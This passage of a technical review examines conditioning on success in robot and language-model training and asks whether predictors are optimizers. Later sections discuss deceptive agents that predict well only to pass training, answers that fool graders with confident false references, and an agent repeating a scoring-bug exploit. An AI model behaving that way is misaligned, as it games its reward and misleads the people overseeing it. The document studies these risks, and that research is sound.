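The rows without corrections are the best evidence for the method itself, since the robot can't have improved there by copying new human examples. Box assembly, however, became slower after the first round before it got faster.

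On the T-shirts and shorts task, Amin and colleagues also trained the model on the same data with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions strongly and mostly ignores bad ones. Both produced far fewer successes per hour than RECAP and struggled to improve on the starting model. The model trained with advantage-weighted regression succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. PPO was stable only when each update was very small.

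This comparison puts PPO at a disadvantage. PPO normally collects new attempts after every few updates, which is difficult with real robots, and here it had to learn from old data. It also needs the probability of each movement, which this kind of network can only approximate. So RECAP looks like the better way to use a fixed batch of robot data, but the result doesn't show that it would beat policy gradients in a simulator, where new attempts are easy to collect.

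### How luck can return through the label

RECAP averages out luck after the 50 steps, because $V(o_{t+N})$ is an average over many possible endings. It doesn't average out luck during those steps. If a shirt happens to fall flat, the movement before it gets a positive label whether or not it was good. During pretraining, the steps cover the entire rest of the attempt, so the label includes all the luck that followed.

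In the gambling example, a small gamble that wins has a measured advantage of 3.17, the same as the safe option. Labeling every above-average result positive therefore has the same effect as conditioning on a return of at least 1 point, which loses 1.38 points on average. A stricter threshold can leave only the large gambles that won with a positive label. With true advantages, which average over each action's wins and losses, only the safe option would be labeled positive.

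Subtracting the value of the starting situation is therefore not enough. The robot receives 50 commands a second, so fifty steps last only about a second, and the problem is probably small in RECAP's later rounds. It would be larger in tasks where a single moment of luck matters a lot, and a strict threshold would make it worse.

### Criticisms and changes in 2026

In *DistAL*, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) criticize RECAP for penalizing every step equally. They argue that the value function therefore mainly learns how far along the task looks, and gives a loose grip on an object about the same value as a firm one. The failure penalty should correct this in principle, because loose grips fail more often, but O'Mahoney and Havoutis consider that signal noisy and indirect. Their replacement reward is higher when the camera images resemble the robot's training data.

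Across eight simulated test conditions, the starting model averaged 75.1% success, a RECAP-style version 77.2% and DistAL 78.4%. Compared with the starting model, the RECAP-style version did much better when the camera moved (61.9% versus 41.5%) but much worse when the layout of objects changed (64.0% versus 77.8%). DistAL treats familiar situations as good, so it can penalize an unusual but successful recovery.

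*ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, questions the rule that expert corrections are always positive. It reports that people who take over a humanoid often hesitate or pull its hands back before they help, and that imitating these corrections directly gave worse results than not using them at all. The method instead penalizes the clumsy start of each correction and uses the value function to score the rest. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

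ROVE also makes the value function optimistic by giving more weight to outcomes that were better than expected. This helps if the better outcomes came from better actions. But the weighting also favors lucky outcomes, so in a task with a lot of chance it could bring back the error that value functions are supposed to remove.

*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weak points between the value function and the robot's movements. Near the threshold, small errors in the value estimates can flip the label, and a few words in the prompt may hardly affect the movement. ALIGN predicts the label directly from two camera images and feeds it into every layer of the part of the network that produces movements. The table shows success rates over 30 attempts per task.

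| Version | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clean and retry-heavy examples | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Label in the style of π\*0.6, in the prompt | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ALIGN's label, in the prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's label, in every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

With the bowls, ALIGN succeeded 27 times and the π\*0.6-style version 15 times, and this full difference is large enough to take seriously. The intermediate steps are less certain because there were so few attempts, and the π\*0.6-style version is a reimplementation from the paper that proposed ALIGN. ALIGN's label is also narrower than advantage. Its network is trained on clean demonstrations to predict whether one image comes well after another, so the label measures progress and doesn't directly measure the chance of eventual success.

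Several other systems change what the policy learns from. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) trains the value function on failures but the policy only on successful attempts, which gives up part of RECAP's idea of learning from everything. *RePO-VLA* (2026) splits an attempt that goes wrong and then recovers, labeling the error 0 and the recovery 1. *GigaBrain-0.5M\** (2026) gives the policy a world model's predictions of the value and future states.

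Amin and colleagues describe RECAP's exploration as mostly greedy, since new behaviour comes only from randomness in the policy and from human corrections. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a second kind of label. It groups demonstrations by how the task was done and asks the robot for a different style in each attempt. A separate network learns which style suits the situation. On four real tasks with only 20 attempts per round, this raised the average success rate by 6.25 percentage points over a similar method without style labels. The paper's evidence that robots' attempts become repetitive during training comes from a policy-gradient method, so it isn't known how much this problem affects RECAP.

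### Which part does the evaluating?

In most of these systems, the network that predicts actions learns which actions go with a label, not whether those actions are good. Another component determines what the label means.

| System | What the action predictor receives | What evaluates the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ESPER | A cluster's average return | The network that learns the averages |
| Dichotomy of Control | A label for the behaviour | The value function, which also picks the label |
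| CFGRL with advantages | A yes-or-no label | A value function |
| CFGRL with goals | A goal | The predictor itself, through the ratio in the guidance formula |
| RECAP | A yes-or-no label | A value function trained on people's judgements of success |

CFGRL with goals is the exception because its label records whether the goal was reached. The ratio of the predictor's probabilities for an action with and without the goal shows how much that action raises the chance of reaching it, so the predictor provides its own evaluation of the action. In RECAP, the corresponding ratio shows only how much more common an action is in stretches of behavior that the value function marked as positive. If the value function overrates a clumsy grip, even a perfectly trained predictor will use that grip more often.

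## Does conditioning on success work in language models?

Conditioning on success works fairly well in language models. A model that continues from a "good" label writes far less offensive text, and a model that trains on its own correct solutions gets better at mathematics, in one comparison almost as much as with reinforcement learning. Adding words to a text involves none of the luck that made the gambling agents fail. The main weakness is the grader, the person or program that decides which texts count as successes.

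### Why text is a favourable case

Russo's example of a deterministic environment is text generation, where the state is the text so far and each action adds one token. Luck therefore adds nothing to Russo's error bound, and exact conditioning on success gives the original policy with its failures removed. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts would solve it every time if conditioned exactly on a correct answer. Conditioning can't do the same for a policy that plays a slot machine, because pulling an arm doesn't determine whether it pays out.

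No trained network comes close to this on new problems, because it would have to predict at the first line which continuation leads to the right answer. In language models, conditioning is therefore less of a difficulty than getting the network to learn enough of the conditional distribution.

Luck affects the outcome again when a task takes more than a single answer. In a conversation, the user's replies are part of the environment. An assistant's top-rated conversations will include many with patient customers, so a model conditioned on a top rating may write as if every customer were patient. Tool use has the same effect. If an agent guesses a file name and the file happens to exist, the guess is included among the successes, while failed guesses are left out.

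Even when the question is fixed, an attempt can be correct by luck. Suppose half of a model's attempts at four-option questions use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, and the other half are guesses. Guesses then make up 22% of the correct attempts. A network that learns from the correct attempts will also guess on new questions, and about three-quarters of those guesses will be wrong.

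### Labelling text with a score

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, added labels during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens to avoid offensive text, avoid leaking personal information, or write Python code that follows a style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code, and they put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then prompted the trained models with the "good" marker.

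Training with labels lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary training. The labelled model did about as well as the ordinary one on language tasks but worse on a programming benchmark. Removing low-scoring documents from the training data also worked well, and worked better than labelling for code style, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. Labels let the network learn vocabulary and facts from bad text without imitating that text when it continues from the "good" label. Weighting each sentence by its reward helped very little.

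Early labels worked better than late ones. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels in the second half of training and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. The models with early labels also resisted hostile prompts better, though their scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of attacks. Such prompts probably lead to contexts for which the training data contain few good continuations, which is the problem of return coverage. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but left it out of the comparison because their runs did worse than supervised training.

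In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on data that included harmful text with a warning tag inserted at random points. When the model writes, a search discards the half of its candidate continuations that make the tag most likely to come next. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on school mathematics, which tends to undo safety training. Afterwards, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model trained with the tags only during fine-tuning.

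The tags probably account for only part of this difference. Maini and colleagues had also added rewritten harmful text, examples of refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data, and these additions alone lowered the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 20.0%. Training on only the safest text instead raised the rate to 43.8%, so removing bad examples can make a model easier to attack.

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used quality labels to make a language model more capable. They had a second language model rate each training document on a five-step scale from low to high, and put the rating in front of the document. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch this way averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. In a related experiment, the labelled model did about as well as the ordinary one when the prompt contained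 no label, so the improvement came from putting a high rating in the prompt.

Some of the gains in larger models look less impressive when compared with the models' original scores. One model had already trained on 18 trillion tokens and solved 92.1% of a set of school mathematics problems. Further training on mathematical text lowered this to 78.3% without labels and 87.5% with them, so the labels only made the decline smaller. On one programming benchmark, labels raised the model's score from 59.0 to 70.0, but on another they lowered it from 59.6 to 55.3. In later fine-tuning on carefully selected data, labels added only 0.8 to 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues think this is because such data vary less in quality, so the label carries less information.

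A label can also be a written critique. *Introspective X Training* reports that replacing the ratings with short critiques added a further 2.6 points on average. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to produce responses that match given feedback, first on stored examples and then on the model's own new responses. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may also learn to follow incorrect critiques.

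*SeDT* (2026) adds return-to-go numbers to the prompts of chat models that were not trained with them, and reports gains of 10 to 18 points in long conversations. However, the numbers marked how important each earlier message was, which is closer to highlighting text than to asking for a high return.

### A Decision Transformer for chat

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, copied the Decision Transformer more directly. They started with an 8-billion-parameter chat model and about 100,000 answers. They scored each answer with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Then they put the score in the prompt and trained the chat model to produce the answer that had received it. At test time, they asked for a score of 5.0.

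| Training method | Average rating by GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | – |
| High-scoring answers only | 6.05 | 52.5 |
| Answers weighted by score | 5.62 | 89 |
| Score in the prompt | 7.06 | 90 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Putting the score in the prompt matched PPO with about an eighth of the computing time. The difference of 0.04 points means little, since each method scored higher on one of the two sets of questions. More surprisingly, training only on high-scoring answers made the model worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that this method needed more tuning.

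The scores averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and most lay between −2.5 and 2.5. A request for 5.0 therefore required the network to extend a trend far beyond most of its examples. This worked here, whereas the high targets on the medium robot logs lowered the score.

### Training on successful answers

The other approach, *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, needs no label. The model writes several answers to each question, a person or program picks out the successful ones, and the model trains on those.

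Zelikman, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning in 2022 with STaR. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the reasoning becomes training data if the answer is correct. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that STaR generates one answer per question and starts each round of training from the original model.

For hard questions, STaR can also put the correct answer in the prompt and have the model write reasoning that leads to it. This produces examples even when ordinary attempts would all fail. But the reasoning may contain a step that only makes sense to someone who already has the answer, much like the log of the expert who always knew which box held the prize.

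Filtering is now a common part of larger training pipelines. Russo mentions its use in Meta's Llama models and in DeepSeek-R1, where it helps to stabilize reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, uses filtering between two stages of reinforcement learning. After the first stage, the model generates four answers to each question, and another language model rejects those with poor reasoning. The filter favours questions on which the remaining answers agree, since a lucky guess is unlikely to recur. A fresh copy of the pretrained model then trains on the selected answers before the second stage.

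### How filtering compares with reinforcement learning

The usual alternative is GRPO, a policy-gradient method that generates several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. It makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, so it also learns from failures. Xiong and colleagues trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems and measured their average accuracy on three benchmarks.

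| Training method | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Correct answers only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Correct answers only, with corrected updates | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

The corrected version accounts for changes in the model since it wrote the answers and limits the size of each update. With these additions, filtering nearly matches GRPO, but it also becomes hardly distinct from reinforcement learning. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) classifies such filtering as a variant of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0.

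Filtering improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to training only on successes, which quickly made the model's answers more alike and left fewer new solutions to find.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap. The task was to apply a series of steps to a range of whole numbers and report the result. Filtering and GRPO used the same 100 training problems and the same number of generated answers. Filtering drew all its answers from the starting model, while GRPO kept generating new ones. The starting model solved 67.3% of the test problems, the filtered model 69.6% and the GRPO model 78.8%.

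Chaudhry also tried three rounds of filtering on a subset of 73 problems. Accuracy rose from 66.9% after one round to 70.1% after three, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO's 77.8%. This 3.2-point gain is uncertain because running the same test on another machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points.

The starting model solved 98 of the first 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts. Exact conditioning on a correct answer would therefore solve about 98% of them, far more than either trained model. Part of the reason for the shortfall is that filtering left few answers to hard problems. These made up about a third of the training problems but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers, so the network trained mostly on what it could already do. GRPO generated the same number of answers each time it used a problem, and raised accuracy on hard test problems from 29% to 58%.

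The two studies' results are compatible, because Xiong and colleagues generated new answers from the current model in every iteration, while Chaudhry's main version of filtering did so only once. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) likewise treats filtering as a middle case between imitating given solutions and GRPO. Collecting new successes therefore seems to matter in language models too, although Chaudhry's experiment can't isolate this effect, because GRPO also learned from failures and used a higher learning rate.

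### When the grader makes mistakes

Mathematics problems have answers that a program can check. For most writing, the grader is a person or another model, and it makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are good, and the grader passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Of 10,000 answers, 95 good ones and 495 bad ones pass. The share of good answers among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 16\%$$

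Conditioning on a pass raises the share of good answers from 1% to 16%, but the other 84% of selected answers are grader errors. If the grader never rejected a good answer, the share of good ones would rise only to 17%. Cutting the pass rate for bad answers from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 66%. If half the answers were good before selection, the original grader would select 95% good ones. Grader errors therefore matter most on hard tasks, which also have the most room for improvement.

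Repetition helps if the grader's errors are random, because each round then multiplies the odds of a good answer by 19. It does not remove the kinds of bad answer that the grader always passes.

| Rounds of conditioning | Good answers, random errors | Good answers, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 78% | 16% |
| 3 | 99% | 16% |

If the grader's errors are consistent, every answer passes after the first round, even though five in six are bad. Reinforcement learning with this grader has the same problem, because good answers and the bad ones that pass get the same reward.

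The chat experiment by Hu and colleagues includes a possible example. One question was how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The model trained with scores gave a figure, credited it to a report by the International Telecommunication Union, and discussed mobile data at length. GPT-4 praised the answer for relying on the report, but the test did not check whether the report existed. The human evaluation covered richness, clarity and tone, but not truthfulness.

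### Asking for ever higher scores

A higher score is better evidence of quality only while good answers reach it more often than bad answers that fool the grader. Suppose the scores of ordinary answers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and better answers tend to score higher. Suppose also that one answer in 1,000 is worthless but fools the grader, for example with confident false references. The scores of these answers have the same spread but an average of 3.

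| Requested score | Worthless answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 97% |

Requesting a higher score improves the answers up to a point. Beyond that, it mostly selects answers that the grader overrates, just as a very high target return selected the erratic lane in the warehouse. These figures are for exact conditioning. When the requested score was rare in training, a real network might extend the trend among ordinary answers, as may have happened in the chat experiment, or imitate the few extreme examples.

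Coarse labels reduce this danger. With the markers used by Korbak and colleagues, a user can request "good" text but not the best-scoring text possible. If a tenth of answers count as good, exact conditioning can make any kind of answer at most ten times as common, so the worthless answers could rise from 0.1% to no more than 1%.

### Conditioning or training on human feedback?

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the standard alternative for qualities that no program can check. It trains a reward model on people's ratings and then trains the language model, often with PPO, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model keeps the language model close to it.

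One argument for conditioning is that it limits how far a model can exploit mistakes in the ratings. In the example with worthless answers, the best policy under RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its score. If the penalty is weak enough for the average score to reach 2.9, about 29% of the answers are worthless. If the model is instead conditioned on a score of exactly 2.9, about 6% are worthless. The share is lower because conditioning excludes answers that score above 2.9, while RLHF favours the extreme scores that worthless answers can reach.

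Another argument for conditioning is that it preserves variety. Suppose two ways to open a story have average ratings of 7.0 and 7.1. With a weak penalty, RLHF would almost always use the second. Conditioning on a rating of 7 would keep both in roughly the proportions found in the data. This is useful when people want several suggestions to choose from, as in brainstorming or autocompletion.

The experiments only partly support this second argument. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training made text somewhat less varied than ordinary training did, though the text didn't collapse into repetition. Xiong and colleagues found that repeated filtering lost variety faster than GRPO did. Only a single round of conditioning keeps roughly the original proportions.

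The two methods are also more alike than they first appear. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* points out that reinforcement learning can count as learning the distribution of responses that get good feedback. For text, this is exactly true if RLHF includes the KL penalty and training is perfect, because the best policy is then the starting model conditioned on the "optimality" event from control as inference. A stronger penalty makes RLHF more cautious, too. The two methods still differ in the event they condition on.

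Conditioning also gives the network a harder task than RLHF does, because the network has to learn what answers look like at every score, including bad ones, rather than just one good way to answer. The chat experiment suggests that this disadvantage can be small, but it is a single comparison from 2023 with one size of model. Conditioning also keeps the network's output close to the kinds of text that people have already rated, which is a drawback if the aim is behaviour that no rated text shows.

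The case for conditioning is weaker for agents that act in the world. An agent that books travel needs one reliable plan more than a variety of plausible ones, and its results again depend partly on luck because other people's actions affect them.

Repetition can also remove the protection against exploiting the ratings. A developer might train on the top tenth of answers, generate new ones, and train on the top tenth of those. Each round can make an answer at most 10 times as common, but the limit grows to 100 times after two rounds and 1,000 after three. By then, an answer that began as one in 1,000 could make up nearly everything the model writes.

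## Do these results show that predictors are distributions and not optimizers?

The results show this only in part. In the gambling example, a return-conditioned model gambles a third of the time although it could have had a sure point every time. Its outputs follow the frequencies in its log rather than maximizing expected return. But this doesn't rule out that such a network plans or optimizes internally, or that its behaviour pursues goals effectively. A network may have to plan in order to predict what a good planner did, and in many settings the most accurate prediction is also the most effective action.

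### Predictors as simulators

The idea that predictors are a different kind of thing from optimizers owes much to *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay is about GPT, janus's name for any transformer trained to predict the next token. It distinguishes the trained network, which it calls the simulator, from the characters and processes that appear in the text, which it calls simulacra. It compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student taking a test, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the laws are bad at the subject. Likewise, a network that continues a story about an ambitious villain doesn't necessarily have the villain's goals, and it will write the villain's downfall just as readily.

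The general principle, called the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own capability.

*Simulators* gives several reasons why the best predictor of human text is not a utility maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value on some fixed scale. The people who wrote the text rarely acted optimally, and they had incompatible goals. Some of the text, such as the year in a timestamp, isn't anyone's attempt to achieve a goal. And when the next word is uncertain, spreading probability over several words lowers the training loss, but uncertainty gives a maximizer no reason to act more randomly. The gambling model is a small example of this last difference.

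Pretraining also does not select for networks that make their future predictions easier, as an agent that wanted to predict well might do by producing monotonous text. The next word in a training document stays the same whatever the network predicts, so training never evaluates the consequences of a prediction.

The essay calls the Decision Transformer a "supreme counterexample" to the assumption that an imitator can't surpass its demonstrators, because it achieved state-of-the-art results despite training on random trajectories. This overstates the evidence, since most of those results came from logs of trained agents. In Key-to-Door, where the data really were random, cloning the successful episodes worked just as well, so the model only had to reproduce the best attempts. janus also correctly notes that a log contains more than its best trajectory, because many trajectories together show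 how the environment works. But a return-conditioned model doesn't necessarily extract this knowledge. With the carts from docks A and B, dynamic programming found the better route, which the conditioned model missed.

*Simulators* limits its account to networks that are *inner-aligned*, meaning that training has actually given them the objective of predicting. The essay lists whether to expect this among its open questions.

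Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues build a safety strategy on a similar view in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They propose treating a language model as a predictor of the world and conditioning it on observations that would lead to useful human work, such as good safety research. They consider several things a language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimizes its own prediction error, and a deceptive agent that predicts well only to get through training. They think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce the deceptive agent, because prediction is a very simple goal for a network that already has a good model of the world, but they want to check this with interpretability tools.

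Hubinger has since become less worried about pretraining. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) gives three of Hubinger's estimates from early 2024: a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment, a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would catastrophically select for misaligned characters, and a 20–25% chance that training on the outcomes of long real-world tasks would catastrophically select for misaligned agents. Hubinger now puts the first at 1–5%, on the grounds that a purely predictive loss should produce a predictor and not an agent.

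Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026) leaves open whether the further training that AI assistants go through after pretraining adds goals beyond producing plausible text. On one view it describes, the language model works like an operating system that runs the assistant as a character, and it only tries to simulate that character's probable behaviour. On the opposite view, the model has its own agency and plays the assistant for its own reasons.

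### Does the model output a distribution?

For targets that are common in the log, the results strongly support the view that predictors are distributions and not optimizers. A well-trained network's outputs are close to the conditional distribution, and the trained gambling agent scored about as badly as that distribution predicts.

However, the network is only part of the agent. Always taking the network's most probable action turns the same outputs into a different policy, which happens to be the best one in the gambling example. The Trajectory Transformer's search does something similar on a larger scale. So a network that outputs a distribution can be part of a system that optimizes.

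A model that doesn't maximize expected return may still be maximizing something else. With a target of 5 points, the model always takes the large gamble, as would an agent maximizing its chance of winning 5 points. Rawat describes asking for a high return in a stochastic environment as "a different optimisation problem". The target of 1 point is more informative, because an agent maximizing its chance of getting exactly 1 point would always take the safe option, while the conditional distribution doesn't put all its probability on that option.

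Hubinger and colleagues compare a Decision Transformer to a *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the best few percent of some ordinary range of actions instead of taking the best one. They like that a user can ask for a moderate level of reward and no more. The comparison holds when outcomes don't depend on luck, but not in the gambling example. There, a quantilizer that picks from the best tenth of choices, ranked by expected return, always takes the safe option and averages 1 point, while a model conditioned on the top tenth of returns always takes the large gamble and averages −5. The two still share one safeguard, since neither can make an action more than ten times as common as it was in the log.

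When a target never occurs in the data, the mathematics doesn't determine the output. Chen and colleagues report that the Decision Transformer can sometimes extrapolate beyond the highest return in its data, as in Seaquest, but on the medium robot logs very high targets lowered the score. Hubinger and colleagues think Decision Transformers are more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning for careless users, who can easily request far more reward than the model has ever seen. The gambling results don't address this concern because they come from targets that the log covers.

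### Can a network plan in order to predict?

Suppose the warehouse has 20 forks in a row and someone moves the parcels every night. A parcel's location can also depend on earlier turns, so the best first turn may depend on what lies at the far end. The log contains each day's map and the route of an expert driver who always finds the best route. A network trains on this log to predict the driver's turns and then receives a new map.

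There are about a million possible routes, and the network has never seen this map, so it can't look up the answer. To predict the first turn reliably, it has to work out from the map which turn begins the best route. Nobody trained it to collect parcels, but it can't reach a low prediction loss without solving the driver's optimization problem, or at least coming close.

We can't tell from the outputs how the network does this. It might compare many routes, work backwards from the last fork as dynamic programming does, or use a shortcut such as turning towards the side with more parcels. If the shortcut gives the right answer on every map in the log, networks using any of these methods have the same training loss. Their outputs differ only on maps where the shortcut fails. In the original warehouse, the parcels never move, so a table with a few entries is enough. The amount of planning that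 prediction requires therefore depends on the data.

Hubinger and colleagues argue along similar lines. People plan, so a network that predicts people well should contain the machinery for long-term optimization, even if it uses that machinery only to predict. A predictor also has limited computing power, so it has to select which parts of the world to model in detail. They conclude that any competent predictor will in practice be a *mesa-optimizer* (a trained system that itself carries out some optimization) "in some capacity".

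Such a network need not have the same goal as the driver. Given a low return as its target, it could use the same knowledge of the map to predict where a poor driver would go wrong. Its planning would then serve to predict the behaviour typical of that return, and it would favour high returns only when given a high return as its target.

Further training could turn a predictor into an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a network might begin by predicting a helpful agent and then, under reinforcement learning, keep only that agent's core decision process, because the narrower task no longer requires it to model anything else. More hopefully, RLHF might only condition the pretrained model on something, such as a helpful author. They call this the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* and consider it plausible but uncertain. They don't expect supervised training on high-reward samples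 to be much safer, since they think it is essentially the same as reinforcement learning. Russo later proved that a single small step of such training is REINFORCE, which supports their view.

Research in 2024 found evidence that a chess policy network, which outputs a probability for each move, had learned to look ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves. The techniques in this work include *probing*, which tests whether a simple classifier can read a piece of information from the network's internal signals, and *activation patching*, which copies internal signals from one run of the network into another to see how the output changes.

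There is also theoretical work on how much look-ahead a transformer can have. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer that searches a network of connected points. With $k$ layers, it looks

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps ahead, which is 2 steps for 3 layers, 9 for 6 layers and 129 for 10. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can reach this construction if the training examples include suitably chosen written-out reasoning.

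Whether a predictor learns to plan also depends on the exact form of the prediction task. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a planning problem in which training a network to predict several tokens ahead produces a circuit that works backward, while ordinary next-token training does not. Both methods train the network only to predict, so knowing that a network learned by predicting isn't enough to tell whether it plans.

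### Inside two small Decision Transformers

Few people have studied the internals of return-conditioned models. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) examines which tokens the network attends to, and notes that fewer tools exist for Decision Transformers than for language models. The most relevant studies are two by Joseph Bloom on agents in small grid worlds.

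In *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), Bloom trained a Decision Transformer with one layer and two attention heads. The agent gets a positive reward for reaching a goal square and −1 for hitting a wall or a moving obstacle. The training data included both successes and failures because it came from an agent that was still learning the task with PPO. The trained network behaved differently depending on its target return.

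| Target return | Walls | Obstacles | Goal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Does not avoid | Avoids |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.9 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

Bloom found what appear to be simple rules inside the network that link a target and a feature of the scene to an action, although from the outside the model looks like an agent that can pursue three different goals. One rule is not to move forward when the target is high and an obstacle is directly ahead. Some of these rules depended on particular parts of the network. When Bloom disabled one attention head, the agent with a target of −1 entered the goal square from above, which it otherwise avoided. Disabling the other head made the agent with a target of 0.9 run into obstacles.

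So behaviour that looks purposeful doesn't require a planner. But this network received only the current view and the target, and it could do the task fairly well by reacting to the square ahead. Bloom also simplified the network and chose training settings to make it easier to interpret, and calls the analysis a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. The analysis doesn't show how a large network would handle a task that requires look-ahead.

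The second study, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023), uses a task that requires memory. The agent sees either a ball or a key at the start of a corridor and must choose the matching object at the far end. Bloom trained a three-layer Decision Transformer, MemoryDT, on 24,000 attempts by an agent that could solve the task. Bloom made that agent's actions much more random in two thirds of the attempts so that the training data would also contain failures.

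MemoryDT walks to the matching object when given a target return of 0.9 and to the wrong one when given a target of 0. A return maximizer would never walk to the wrong object, whatever the target, so in this respect the outputs clearly depend on the requested outcome.

In one of the four possible layouts, MemoryDT with a high target reaches the end of the corridor, turns round to look at the first object again, and only then goes to the matching one. But with a target of 0 in the same layout, it turns towards the wrong object 88% of the time. The network therefore has information about which object is wrong, but doesn't use it straight away when the target is high. Perhaps the recorded agent also looked back in this layout, and MemoryDT reproduces this behaviour along with the success. An agent that maximized return would have no reason to look back if it could already use the information,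 because the delay would lower its return.

Bloom traced the information about the first object from the observation that shows it to the point where the network chooses, but could not fully explain the mechanism. A follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, reports extensive structure in how the network represents the grid world. Neither finding is evidence of search, and the task has only one real decision, so there is little to search over.

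### How well can a distribution pursue a goal?

A predictor can behave exactly like an optimizer. If the environment is deterministic and the log covers the best return, the distribution conditioned on that return is an optimal policy, and nobody could distinguish the model from a maximizer by watching it. The same is true if every attempt in the log came from a maximizer. *Simulators* asks whether a simulator and a reinforcement learning agent become the same thing in that case. They do behave the same way, at least in situations that the log covers.

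A conditioned model can also recover from disturbances because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, it doesn't commit to a complete plan at the start. If someone pushes the cart off course, it can still reach its target, provided the log contains examples of how to get there from the new position.

Luck, poor return coverage or a flawed criterion can each remove this competence. Repetition can increase it, including at things nobody wanted the model to do. This matters for a safety argument about agents that learn first from human demonstrations and then from their own attempts. If no human in the log ever knocks over a vase, a model conditioned on good human attempts will rarely do so either, even if vases don't affect the score. According to the argument, if the agent happens to find a new and harmful way to score highly, that behaviour will still be rare in its data and will spread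 slowly enough for people to intervene.

The objection is that a capable network learns how its environment works, so one example could be enough to change its strategy. Suppose an agent has a log of 10,000 attempts, nearly all with returns around 100. In one attempt, it happened to exploit a scoring bug and got a return of 10,000. If the exploit always works again, the lowest possible return is 0, and training is perfect, then how often the agent repeats the exploit depends on how its users set the target.

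| Rule for setting the target | Share of new attempts that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| Any return in the top 5% of the log | 0.2% |
| A random draw that favours high returns, as in Lee and colleagues' rule | 67% |
| Exactly the best return so far | 100% |

With the first rule, the slow-spread argument is right at the start. The top 5% consists of 500 attempts, and 499 of them don't use the exploit. A network that switched to the exploit entirely would predict those 499 very badly, so its training loss keeps it from switching. The other two rules make the exploit common at once, although the log and the network are the same. (The 67% assumes that the users apply Lee and colleagues' formula once, at the start of an attempt, with 10,000 as the new highest return.)

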